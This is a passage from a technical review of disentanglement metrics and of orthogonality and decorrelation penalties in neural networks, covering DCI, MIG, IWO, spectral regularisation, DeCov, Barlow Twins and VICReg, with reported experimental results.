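This is the 45° rotation from the first section, so the feature directions are orthogonal and a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly. The probe gives the two latents equal weight, so every entry of R is ½. Each row of P is then (½, ½), which has a base-2 entropy of 1, so D = 0. Completeness is 0 for the same reason, while informativeness is 1. Eastwood and colleagues point out that a code that mixes all factors evenly always gets the lowest possible D, even though a linear probe can recover the factors perfectly.

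MIG is 0 as well. Half of the time z₁ is 0, which leaves g₁ completely uncertain, so z₁ carries half a bit of information about g₁. Because z₂ carries the same amount, the gap between them is 0.

The comparison case uses the two directions from the first section with a cosine of 0.3, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.3, 0.954), which give the code z₁ = g₁ + 0.3g₂ and z₂ = 0.954g₂. The last column of the table is 1 minus the squared cosine between the feature directions. The DCI importances are the absolute coefficients of a linear probe on latents rescaled to equal variance.

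| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | MCC | R² | 1 − cos² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the latents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal, turned by 45° | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Skewed, cosine 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.91 |

MIG, DCI disentanglement and MCC all rank the skewed code above the rotated one, although only the skewed code has interference. R² is the same for all three codes.

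Which ranking is better depends on how people will use the code. Someone who inspects or changes one latent at a time needs alignment, because changing z₁ alone in the rotated code changes both factors. Someone who moves the code along a feature's direction, as in steering, only needs the directions to be orthogonal. Geyer and colleagues argue that alignment matters little because anyone who knows the factors can rotate an orthogonal code onto the axes, but finding that rotation takes labelled examples. Without labels, users can't tell where the factors lie in the rotated code, while in an aligned code they only have to search L coordinates.

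### Importance-weighted orthogonality

The squared cosine works only if each factor has a single direction, but a factor can occupy several dimensions, as hue does when it is represented as a circle. Importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO), a score proposed by Geyer and colleagues, compares whole subspaces instead.

A factor's subspace can be defined as everything at right angles to the directions along which the code can move without changing the factor's value. A chain of linear layers finds this subspace by removing one dimension of the code at a time. After each layer, a separate nonlinear network predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions. All the networks train together, so each layer learns to discard the dimension that matters least for the prediction. Working back through the chain gives a set of orthonormal vectors b₁, …, b_L, ordered from most to least important.

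The weight of each vector depends on how much the prediction suffers without it. If 𝓛ₗ is the error with l dimensions left, 𝓛₀ the error of always guessing the average, and 𝓛_R the lowest error, the weight is

αₗ = (𝓛ₗ₋₁ − 𝓛ₗ) / (𝓛₀ − 𝓛_R)

The score for factors j and k is then

IWO = 1 − Σₗ Σₘ √(αₗ⁽ʲ⁾ αₘ⁽ᵏ⁾) (bₗ⁽ʲ⁾ · bₘ⁽ᵏ⁾)²

Because of the weights, a shared dimension that hardly matters to either factor lowers the score only slightly. IWO is 1 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 0 if both factors depend equally on the same dimensions. For two factors with one dimension each, it reduces to 1 − cos², the last column of the table above. A companion score, importance-weighted rank (IWR), measures how few dimensions each factor depends on.

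These subspaces show where a factor can be read from the code, not how the code moves when the factor changes. For two factors in a plane the two angles agree up to sign, but with more factors they can differ. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) takes the second approach for a representation f with two factors x and y:

1 − |⟨∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y⟩| / (‖∂f/∂x‖² + ‖∂f/∂y‖²)

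This score needs no probe, but it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. Two parallel vectors score 0.5 if they are equally long and 0.90 if one is a tenth as long as the other. A cosine avoids this defect because it depends only on the angle. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) projects the code onto estimated factor directions before computing the older scores. If those directions are correct, this would raise MIG from 0 to 1 in the 45° example.

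Geyer and colleagues tested IWO on artificial codes with known subspaces. In one test, each of five factors depended on a different pair of the ten latents. DCI disentanglement was 0.99 and IWO was 0.98. Randomly rotating the code lowered DCI disentanglement to 0.21 but did not change IWO. When the factors' subspaces overlapped, IWO was 0.61 with or without the rotation.

They then examined whether the scores predict how useful a code is. They trained VAEs with six objectives on six datasets, using six regularisation strengths and ten random seeds, which gave 2,160 codes. They trained three kinds of model to predict the factors from each code, then correlated the models' performance with the scores. The table gives these correlations averaged over the six objectives.

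| Model that predicts the factors | DCI disentanglement | MIG | IWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

The decision trees in a random forest split the data on one latent at a time, so they benefit from alignment. Logistic regression and the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, begin with weighted sums of latents, so they can undo a rotation. On average, the results fit this explanation, but they vary a lot. On a coloured version of dSprites, for example, the correlation between IWO and the perceptron's performance was −0.25.

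Geyer and colleagues conclude that a code's usefulness may depend more on orthogonality than on disentanglement. But some of IWO's advantage may arise because it partly measures how well a code predicts the factors, which the downstream tasks also measured. If even the best predictor makes errors, IWO spreads the remaining error evenly over all L dimensions as extra importance, so a code with no information about any factor gets an IWO of 0. DCI measures prediction separately, in its informativeness score.

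A latent that predicts one factor well can still affect others when it is changed. Geyer and colleagues illustrate this with a single VAE trained on 3DShapes. When they moved the code along the most important component for a factor, mainly that factor changed in the rebuilt image. When they instead changed the latent that DCI rated most important for floor colour, the viewing angle changed too.

### Stress tests with constructed encoders

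A trained network may score poorly because its features are entangled or because the metric is flawed. To separate these causes, Joshi and colleagues constructed codes directly from the factors instead of training a network. They knew exactly how good each code was, so they could attribute any wrong score to the metric. Most of the tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

Correlated factors misled several scores. For a code that mixed the factors linearly, MCC rose to as much as 0.97 as the correlation ρ between factors grew, although the mixing stayed the same. Their derivation includes two latents g₁ + εg₂ and εg₁ + g₂, each of which has a correlation with its own factor of

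(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the two feature directions have a cosine of 0.8. Each latent's correlation with its factor rises from 0.89 when the factors are independent to 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, because the unwanted factor in each latent then resembles the wanted one. Correlation between the factors can also lower the score. In the 45° code, z₂ is the difference between the factors, and MCC falls from 0.71 towards 0.5 as ρ approaches 1.

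For a perfect code, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation ρ between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. If two factors are nearly the same, the latent for one has almost as much information about the other, so the gap in mutual information that MIG measures shrinks. DCI disentanglement was less sensitive to correlation, but it was close to zero for even moderately mixed codes, so they were hard to tell from useless ones.

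Other tests left factors out of the code. Joshi and colleagues report perfect DCI disentanglement even when nine of ten factors are missing. They prove that, with independent factors and unlimited data, the score stays perfect and only informativeness falls, because a missing factor has no importance for any latent and so drops out of the weighted average. However, they describe their detailed results as showing a steady decline in DCI disentanglement as factors are removed. Differences in how the importances in R are scaled may explain the discrepancy. Their proof leaves the importances unscaled, whereas Eastwood and colleagues make them add up to 1 for every factor, even one missing from the code. With a single latent, all entries of R would then be 1, and D would be 0 instead of 1. Published DCI values may therefore not be comparable unless they use the same scaling.

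MCC stayed at 1 even with a single factor left, because it was averaged only over the remaining latents. R² correctly fell in proportion to the number of independent factors lost. None of the scores distinguished missing factors that were redundant, because they depended on two others, from those that were not. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage is current times resistance, so a code that contains current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. R² and DCI disentanglement still fell when such a factor was missing, while MCC stayed at 1 whether or not the missing factor was redundant.

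Codes with more latents than factors caused further errors. For linearly mixed codes, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten. MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 when each factor was spread over more latents, even though the latents together still determined that factor. These errors matter for SAEs, which have many latents and often few labelled samples.

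Small samples can also make a useless code look good. When the codes were pure noise and had half as many latents as there were samples, MCC reached 0.83. MCC selects the best match for each factor from m latents, and with n samples the largest chance correlation is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

This is the nearest-neighbour formula for random directions, with samples in place of dimensions, because a correlation is the cosine between two centred lists of values. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above about 0.1, but their formula depends on more than that ratio. It gives 0.48 for ten latents and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, where the ratio is the same. They also recommend scoring a random code with the same numbers of latents and samples and reporting the result as a baseline, which is safer than relying on the ratio.

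R² was the most robust score overall. It stayed near zero for random codes, and when the code contained all the factors, it did not depend on the correlation between them. However, it collapsed for some nonlinear codes with extra latents. Its main limitation is that it is 1 for any code from which a linear probe can recover the factors, whether the latents match the factors or are a rotation of them. This includes codes with nearly parallel feature directions, so a high R² is not evidence of orthogonality.

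These tests did not cover discrete factors or encoders with random outputs. VAE encoders have random outputs, and shape is a discrete factor in both dSprites and 3DShapes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the usual benchmarks.

### Different winners on the same data

The choice of score can determine which training objective appears to work best. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of autoencoder on 3DShapes, with three random seeds each. The two leading models were β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II, which penalize their latents in different ways.

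| Score on 3DShapes | β-VAE | DIP-VAE-II |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| SAP | 0.224 | 0.231 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.805 | 0.867 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.871 | 0.996 |

β-VAE has almost twice the MIG of DIP-VAE-II, but DIP-VAE-II has a nearly perfect FactorVAE score. The other two differences are weaker evidence. DIP-VAE-II's DCI value comes from only two seeds, because the third gave an infinite result, and its SAP score varied between seeds by far more than its lead. Roy and colleagues suggest that DIP-VAE-II's latents predict individual factors well without matching them one to one.

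*From Core to Detail* (2026) explains a similar disagreement by comparing VAEs with flows, generative models that transform data by invertible steps. On 3DShapes, all the flows had a lower MIG than three of the VAEs, but one flow had the highest DCI disentanglement of all the models, 0.52 against 0.42 for a VAE called β-TCVAE. The flows spread each hue evenly over a pair of latents. MIG counts this as entanglement because the two best latents tie. The spreading does not lower DCI disentanglement, because each latent in the pair can still encode only one factor, and it does not lower the FactorVAE score either.

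## Penalties that make weight matrices orthogonal

Researchers first made weight matrices orthogonal so that deep networks would be easier to train. A layer with m inputs and n neurons computes Wᵀx before its activation function, where column i of W contains the incoming weights of neuron i. If W is square and its columns are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1), Wᵀx has the same length as x. Signals can then pass through many layers without growing or shrinking, apart from the effect of the activation functions. Even if the weights start out this way, training easily destroys the property unless something maintains it, according to *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (Bansal, Chen and Wang, 2018).

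### Hard constraints

The strictest approach keeps W on the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. An ordinary training step moves W off this set, so the algorithm has to bring it back, which it can do with a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. U and V have orthonormal columns, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks vectors. Replacing Σ with the identity gives UVᵀ, the nearest matrix to W with orthonormal columns.

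Repeating this decomposition for every layer during training takes a lot of computing time, even on graphics processors. The constraint is also impossible to satisfy when n is larger than m, because at most m columns can be orthogonal in m dimensions. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier method that divides such a matrix into groups and makes the columns orthonormal only within each group, so columns from different groups can still overlap.

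Hard constraints also reduce the network's freedom. For the n columns of a square matrix to be orthonormal, they must satisfy n(n + 1)/2 equations, which leaves the matrix with slightly less than half of its n² degrees of freedom.

Computing time is no longer a strong objection to strict orthogonality. *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* (2025) used a soft penalty because strict orthogonality required too much computation. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, replaced nearly all the matrix decompositions with a polynomial that needs only matrix multiplications. Their constrained training was less than 2% slower than unconstrained training in a model with 360 million parameters.

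### Four soft penalties

Bansal and colleagues compared four penalties that discourage violations without forbidding them. The simplest, soft orthogonality, is

λ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty grows with overlaps between columns and with squared lengths that differ from 1. The gradient, 4λW(WᵀW − I), needs only matrix multiplications.

This penalty cannot reach zero when W has more columns than rows. At least n − m of the n eigenvalues of WᵀW are then zero, and each adds 1 to the sum. The minimum is therefore n − m, which W reaches when its rows are orthonormal. As with the sum of squared inner products, a matrix with duplicate columns can reach this minimum.

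Double soft orthogonality adds the same term for the rows:

λ(‖WᵀW − I‖²_F + ‖WWᵀ − I‖²_F)

Bansal and colleagues designed the two-sided penalty to cover matrices of either shape. However, expanding the squares shows that its first term always equals its second plus n − m. Since n − m is constant, the two terms have the same gradient, so the penalty is equivalent to the one-sided penalty with λ doubled.

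The third penalty is λ times the largest absolute entry of WᵀW − I. If all columns have length 1, this entry is the mutual coherence, which cannot be zero when n is larger than m, by the Welch bound. Only the largest entry affects the penalty, so each training step corrects just one pair of columns or one column's length.

The fourth is the spectral penalty, λσ(WᵀW − I), where σ is the largest singular value. It equals λ times the largest change W can make to the squared length of a unit vector z, |‖Wz‖² − 1|. Bansal and colleagues derive it from the restricted isometry property, a signal-processing condition that requires every small set of a matrix's columns to behave almost like an orthogonal set, but they apply the condition to all columns at once.

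Computing σ exactly takes on the order of n³ operations, so they estimate it by power iteration. Starting from a random vector v, they compute

u = (WᵀW − I)v,  v′ = (WᵀW − I)u,  σ ≈ ‖v′‖ / ‖u‖

and by default repeat the procedure twice. Each multiplication strengthens the part of the vector that the matrix stretches most, so the ratio approaches σ. Multiplying by W and then by Wᵀ takes only on the order of mn operations.

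The spectral penalty has its own problem with wide matrices. If n is larger than m, W maps some nonzero vector to zero, so σ is at least 1. Once no squared singular value of W exceeds 2, σ is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero, however much the columns overlap. Power iteration gives only a rough estimate of σ, which still varies with the other singular values, so some gradient remains in practice.

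The penalties can also rank the same overlaps differently. The table shows their values for two sets of four unit vectors, with λ = 1.

| Four unit vectors | Soft orthogonality | Largest entry | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs with cosine 0.3, other pairs orthogonal | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All six pairs with cosine 0.173 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Soft orthogonality gives the two sets the same penalty. The largest entry is smaller in the second set, where the overlap is spread evenly, but the spectral penalty is higher because small overlaps add up. The sum of its four vectors, each multiplied by ½, has a squared length of 1.52, compared with 1 for orthogonal vectors.

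### Results on image classifiers

Bansal and colleagues tested the penalties on convolutional networks, whose neurons, called filters, each scan an image for a local pattern. They turned each filter's weights into one column of W. The table gives the error rates for three network designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Penalty | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
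| None | 25.42% | 20.50% | 18.53% |
| Soft orthogonality | 25.01% | 18.56% | 17.59% |
| Double soft orthogonality | 25.83% | 18.21% | 19.78% |
| Largest entry | 25.43% | 18.90% | 17.62% |
| Spectral | 25.14% | 18.19% | 16.99% |

The spectral penalty did best on two of the three networks. On Wide ResNet, it also beat the hard constraint with groups of columns, which had an error of 18.76%. Bansal and colleagues also measured top-5 error on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. This is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five classes the network ranks highest. The spectral penalty lowered it from 9.84% to 8.32% for ResNet-34, but only from 7.02% to 6.87% for the deeper ResNet-50.

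The two-sided penalty nearly matched the best result on Wide ResNet but did worse than no penalty on the other two networks. Bansal and colleagues blame the added row term. Since that term only doubles λ, the cause is more likely an overly strong penalty or random variation between runs.

All four penalties sped up early training, but their benefit later faded, and sometimes they did slight harm. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with λ between 0.1 and 0.2, reduced it to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ after 20, 50 and 70 passes through the data, and set it to zero after 120. Without this schedule, the error of Wide ResNet with the spectral penalty was 0.90 percentage points higher, though still lower than with no penalty. Wide ResNet trained for 200 passes, so it had no penalty to keep its weights orthogonal during the last 80.

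The networks in the comparison also differed in weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so works against a penalty that pulls column lengths towards 1. The original networks used weight decay, but Bansal and colleagues reduced it to almost nothing for the spectral penalty. Some of the improvement may come from this reduction or from controlling column lengths, rather than from making the columns orthogonal.

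### Separating lengths from angles

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs* that soft orthogonality badly mixes the goals of making filters orthogonal and giving them unit length. In a ResNet-56 they trained without a penalty, the filters' average squared length ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 across layers. Two filters with a squared length of 0.06 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 have an inner product of only 0.03. Their lengths contribute 1.77 to the soft orthogonality penalty and their overlap contributes 0.002, so training lowers the penalty mainly by lengthening the filters.

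Wu and colleagues therefore separated the diagonal from the rest:

√(Σᵢ<ⱼ cos²(wᵢ, wⱼ)) + β √(Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − 1)²)

The first part depends only on angles, the second depends only on lengths, and β sets the balance between them. In the first group of layers of ResNet-56, the standard deviation of the cosines was 0.25 without a penalty, 0.05 with soft orthogonality, 0.02 with the spectral penalty and less than 0.01 with the new penalty.

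Making weights more orthogonal did not reliably improve accuracy. With the new penalty, ResNet-56 reached 93.15%, compared with 93.25% without a penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.67 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 0.39 on Wide ResNet. The change in accuracy was more closely related to width than to depth. The three narrowest networks all did slightly worse with the strict penalty, and the wider ones all improved. Wu and colleagues, however, write that strict orthogonality helps shallow networks and loses its value with depth.

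They also tried a relaxed version that exempts some of the most strongly correlated pairs of filters from the penalty. It had the highest average accuracy in all seven networks, although it beat the spectral penalty by as little as 0.04 points.

They also retested the spectral penalty with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where it improved accuracy by 0.79 points, averaged over three runs. Bansal and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.31 points from a similar baseline. The training procedures differed, so this is not an exact replication, but the smaller figure is probably a better estimate of the gain.

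### Tests on transformers

Tests on language models have mostly used hard constraints. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Orthonormal columns lowered the validation loss from 3.3855 to 3.3679. Letting the column lengths vary in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), while keeping the columns orthogonal, lowered it further to 3.3544. Each figure comes from a single run, and Yoshihara did not tune the settings separately for each method.

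Hu and colleagues ran a larger test that controlled for length. They divided the weight vectors of each matrix into blocks of d and made the vectors within a block orthogonal, while learning each vector's length separately from its direction. With d = 1, the method controls lengths but doesn't constrain angles, so any further change at larger d comes from orthogonality. The table shows the validation loss of their 360-million-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

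| Constraint | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.475 |
| d = 1, lengths only | 2.462 |
| d = 8 | 2.463 |
| d = 32 | 2.467 |
| d = 128 | 2.481 |
| d = 1,024 | 2.617 |

All of the improvement came from treating length and direction separately. Orthogonality had no clear effect in small blocks and did harm in large ones. With d = 32, the harm shrank from 0.005 to less than 0.001 as the model grew to 3.1 billion parameters, but orthogonality still did not help.

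The weight vectors had little overlap to remove. Within groups of 32 weight vectors, the mean absolute cosine was 0.030 with d = 1, compared with 0.025 for random vectors. Another variant mixed the vectors in each block after making them orthogonal, which raised the mean to 0.052. Its loss was within 0.001 of the d = 1 result at all three model sizes.

A fine-tuning experiment by Hu and colleagues had the same outcome. They adapted an existing language model by training small additional matrices, using a method whose published version makes the matrices' columns orthonormal. Fixing only the column lengths raised accuracy by 2.12 percentage points. Also making the columns orthogonal lowered it by 0.09 points.

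All the models in the table above used Muon, an optimiser that approximately orthogonalises each update to a weight matrix but not the matrix itself. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* proposes a variant that keeps the weights orthonormal, and Yoshihara used this variant. At every size Hu and colleagues tested, it did worse than controlling lengths alone.

Hu and colleagues did not test soft penalties. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) applied a soft penalty to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to two of eight subnetworks called experts. The penalty treats each expert's weight matrix as one long vector and sums the squared cosines between these vectors. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.94 without the penalty and 6.00 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

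The mean squared cosine between the experts' weights rose from only 0.0005 without the penalty to 0.0028 at the largest λ. Kim suggests that the penalty interfered with normal training. But a stronger penalty should lower the quantity it penalizes, so a bug in the implementation could also explain the rise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about penalties that work as intended.

### Effects on activations and features

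These experiments measured accuracy, loss and training stability. None tested whether the networks became easier to understand or whether people could change one feature without affecting others. There are also mathematical reasons not to expect either benefit from orthogonal weights alone.

A square orthogonal matrix preserves angles, so two feature directions that enter a layer with a cosine of 0.3 still have a cosine of 0.3 after multiplication by Wᵀ. A linear layer can make them orthogonal only if its weight matrix is not. The corrected readouts v₁ = (1, −0.314) and v₂ = (0, 1.048) from the first section remove all interference between two such features, and have a cosine of −0.3 with each other. A penalty that made these readouts orthogonal would bring the interference back.

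Orthogonal weights do not guarantee uncorrelated activations either, because the inputs may be correlated or have unequal variances. Even if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the activation function can create correlation. Suppose the weight matrix is the identity and the input is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but after a ReLU each neuron is active a quarter of the time and the two are never active together, so their correlation is −1/3.

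Kim's penalty has an additional weakness, because it compares whole matrices. The matrices

W₁ = [1 0; 0 1],  W₂ = [1 0; 0 −1]

are orthogonal when treated as long vectors, since the products of their entries add up to 1 − 1 = 0. Yet both turn the input (1, 0) into the same output. In Kim's model, the mean squared cosine between the outputs of experts active on the same token was about 0.57 without the penalty, roughly a thousand times the value for their weights. It stayed between 0.56 and 0.60 at the penalty strengths Kim tabulates.

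In attention layers, the angles between weight vectors may not affect what the network computes. The attention score between two tokens depends on the product W_QW_Kᵀ of the query and key matrices. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that rotating both matrices together leaves every score unchanged. In the basic form of attention, one can also factor W_Q into QR, where Q has orthonormal columns. Using Q as the query matrix and W_KRᵀ as the key matrix keeps every score the same, so any such attention head can have orthogonal query weights without changing its behaviour.

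## Penalties that decorrelate activations or separate concepts

Researchers can penalise correlation between activations directly, instead of relying on orthogonal weights. They can estimate how any two neurons vary together from the activations on each training batch, which often contains a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

### Covariance between hidden activations

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, designed a penalty called DeCov for image classifiers. Let aᵢⁿ be the activation of neuron i on example n in a batch of N, μᵢ its average over the batch, and Cᵢⱼ the covariance of neurons i and j over the batch. DeCov is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of C:

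½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The diagonal entries are the neurons' variances. Cogswell and colleagues left them out because they saw no reason to keep the range of the activations small. Leaving them out also made larger networks train more stably.

The gradient with respect to aᵢⁿ is

(2/N) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ (aⱼⁿ − μⱼ)

The original formula lacks the factor of 2, which only changes the strength of the penalty. Training lowers a neuron's activation on an example if a positively correlated neuron is unusually active on the same example. A neuron near its average activation has almost no influence on other neurons, so a detector for cats' ears has little effect when an image contains no cat.

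DeCov is zero if every activation is constant, for example because all the weights into the layer are zero. A classifier can't work with constant activations, but training can still lower DeCov by shrinking the activations. Halving them all divides DeCov by 16 without changing their correlations, and doubling the next layer's weights restores the output.

Cogswell and colleagues tested DeCov on images of two handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, the right digit was always between 5 and 9 if the left one was between 0 and 4. In the test images, the digits were unrelated, so a network that used one digit to guess the other would make mistakes. The table gives test accuracies averaged over four runs. Dropout, an older method, switches off random neurons during training.

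| Method | Left digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.94% | 96.75% |
| Dropout | 98.45% | 97.39% |
| DeCov | 98.74% | 97.99% |
| Both | 98.59% | 97.81% |

DeCov helped most with the right digit, where the misleading pattern did the most harm. But the higher accuracy is not evidence that each neuron responded to only one digit. If one neuron fired exactly when the left digit was below 5, and another fired exactly when the right digit was 5 or more, their correlation on the training images would be 0.58. DeCov would penalise this pair even though each neuron responds to only one digit.

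### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Decorrelation later became common in self-supervised learning, which trains networks on images without labels. The network receives two distorted views of each image, such as different crops with altered colours, and is trained to produce similar outputs, called embeddings, for both. If agreement is the only objective, the network can satisfy it by giving every image the same embedding, a useless solution known as collapse.

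Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevent collapse with correlations. If Cᵢⱼ is now the correlation between dimension i of the first view's embedding and dimension j of the second's, their loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term makes each dimension agree across the two views, and the second decorrelates different dimensions. Rescaling a dimension does not change its correlations, so shrinking the embeddings does not lower the loss.

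Zbontar and colleagues tested both terms by training a linear classifier on the network's features to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 71.4% with both terms, 57.3% with only the first, and 0.1%, chance level, with only the second. In a version without normalisation in the hidden layers, replacing correlations with covariances lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 53.4%.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, kept the covariances and added an explicit penalty on low variance. For n images with embeddings z and z′ of d dimensions, their loss combines three terms:

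- Invariance: s = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖², the average squared distance between the two views' embeddings.
- Variance: v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + ε)), where Varⱼ is the variance of dimension j over the batch and ε is 0.0001. This term is zero once every dimension has a standard deviation of about 1.
- Covariance: c = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ², where C contains the covariances within one set of views, as in DeCov.

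The total loss is 25s + 25[v(z) + v(z′)] + c(z) + c(z′), where s is the invariance term, v the variance term and c the covariance term. Without the variance term, shrinking the embeddings to zero would minimize the loss, because multiplying them all by t multiplies the invariance term by t² and the covariance term by t⁴. In experiments by Bardes and colleagues, the embeddings collapsed when the loss had only these two terms. The invariance and variance terms together gave an accuracy of 57.5%, and adding the covariance term raised it to 68.6%.

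Adding the variance and covariance terms had little effect on BYOL and SimSiam, which avoid collapse by treating the two views differently. BYOL's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 69.5%, and SimSiam's fell from 67.9% to 67.6%. Bardes and colleagues found that both methods already reduce correlations between features without a penalty.

The variance term uses the standard deviation instead of the variance itself, a choice Bardes and colleagues considered crucial. The gradient of the variance is proportional to a value's distance from the average, so it vanishes as the embeddings approach their average. The gradient of the standard deviation divides that distance by the standard deviation, so it keeps its size.

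*The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (Dizayee, 2026) tested this argument on small images in ten classes. At the default weight of 1, the variance version reached 89.53% and the standard-deviation version 89.58%. The variance version collapsed at weights of 0.35 and below, while the standard-deviation version still worked at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.003. The variance version's push against collapse fades as the embeddings shrink, but the pull between the two views weakens too, so a large enough weight can still prevent collapse. The standard deviation is therefore safer but not essential. Of the two successors Dizayee names, LeJEPA replaces both the variance and covariance terms, and VISReg keeps a standard-deviation term.

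Neither Barlow Twins nor VICReg can fully decorrelate a batch at its default settings of 8,192 dimensions and 2,048 images per batch. Each dimension is a list of 2,048 values with the mean subtracted, and at most 2,047 such lists can be mutually orthogonal. By the Welch bound, the typical correlation between dimensions within a set of views is at least 0.019. This is harmless, since unrelated dimensions would have chance correlations of about 0.022 in a batch of this size.

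For interpretability, it matters more that users discard the penalized layers after training and keep the features from an earlier layer. According to Bardes and colleagues, decorrelating the embeddings also decorrelates these features, and the nonlinear layers in between help remove dependencies other than correlation. The penalty compares only two dimensions at a time. For example, if x and y are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, then x, y and xy are uncorrelated in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) addresses this limitation in Barlow Twins.

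The penalties can also apply directly to the layers of an ordinary classifier. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) adds VICReg's variance and covariance terms to supervised training but leaves out the invariance term because it does little to diversify features.

### Correlated factors and rotated neurons

If the factors in the data are correlated, uncorrelated neurons cannot each represent one of them. Suppose two factors g₁ and g₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and two neurons have activations z = Wg. The columns of W are the feature directions, and the covariance matrix of the activations is

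cov(z) = WΣWᵀ, with Σ = [1 0.6; 0.6 1]

The table compares three choices of W.

| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Correlation between neurons | Cosine between feature directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per neuron | g₁ | g₂ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Turned by 45° | 0.71g₁ + 0.71g₂ | 0.71g₁ − 0.71g₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Whitened | 1.19g₁ − 0.40g₂ | −0.40g₁ + 1.19g₂ | 0 | −0.6 |

The first code is the easiest to interpret, but it is the only one with a nonzero DeCov penalty (0.36). In the second code, the feature directions are still orthogonal and the neurons are uncorrelated, but one neuron represents the sum of the factors and the other their difference. Readings along the two feature directions are still exact, so their correlation is 0.6. Accurate readings of correlated factors are always correlated, and a penalty that removes the correlation between the readings makes them less accurate.

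Whitening means transforming activations so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. VICReg pushes embeddings towards this state. In the second code, the neurons have variances of 1.6 and 0.4, so it is not white. Making it white requires WΣWᵀ = I, and therefore

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

When activations are whitened, the Gram matrix of the feature directions is the inverse of the factors' covariance matrix. For two factors with correlation ρ, the cosine between their directions is −ρ, so whitening creates interference between correlated features even if their directions were orthogonal before. In the table's last code, steering by one unit along the first direction lowers the reading along the second by 0.6.

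If the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, this conflict disappears, but decorrelation still does not lead to single-concept neurons. Rotating white activations by an orthogonal matrix R gives the covariance

cov(Rz) = RIRᵀ = I

so they remain white. The rotation does not change the distance between two views' embeddings either, so all three terms of VICReg stay the same. The last layer before the loss is linear in both VICReg and Barlow Twins and can include any rotation. A network with one concept per neuron and one in which every neuron mixes all the concepts can therefore have the same loss.

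DeCov does not require equal variances and is more sensitive to rotation. If the variances differ, its penalty is lowest when the features align with the principal axes, which are uncorrelated directions ordered from greatest variance to least. These axes may not match concepts, as the second code in the table shows. Penalties on total correlation, which are used in generative models, require independence, so they can rule out some rotations that decorrelation allows.

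### Separating inputs instead of neurons

A different kind of penalty pushes apart the activations of different inputs. To compare the two, let K be a table of activations with one row per dimension and one column per input. The entries of KKᵀ are inner products between dimensions, and those of KᵀK are inner products between inputs. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, define a penalty on each matrix, L_dim and L_input, as the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries. Their theorem is

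L_dim + Σ (row lengths)⁴ = L_input + Σ (column lengths)⁴

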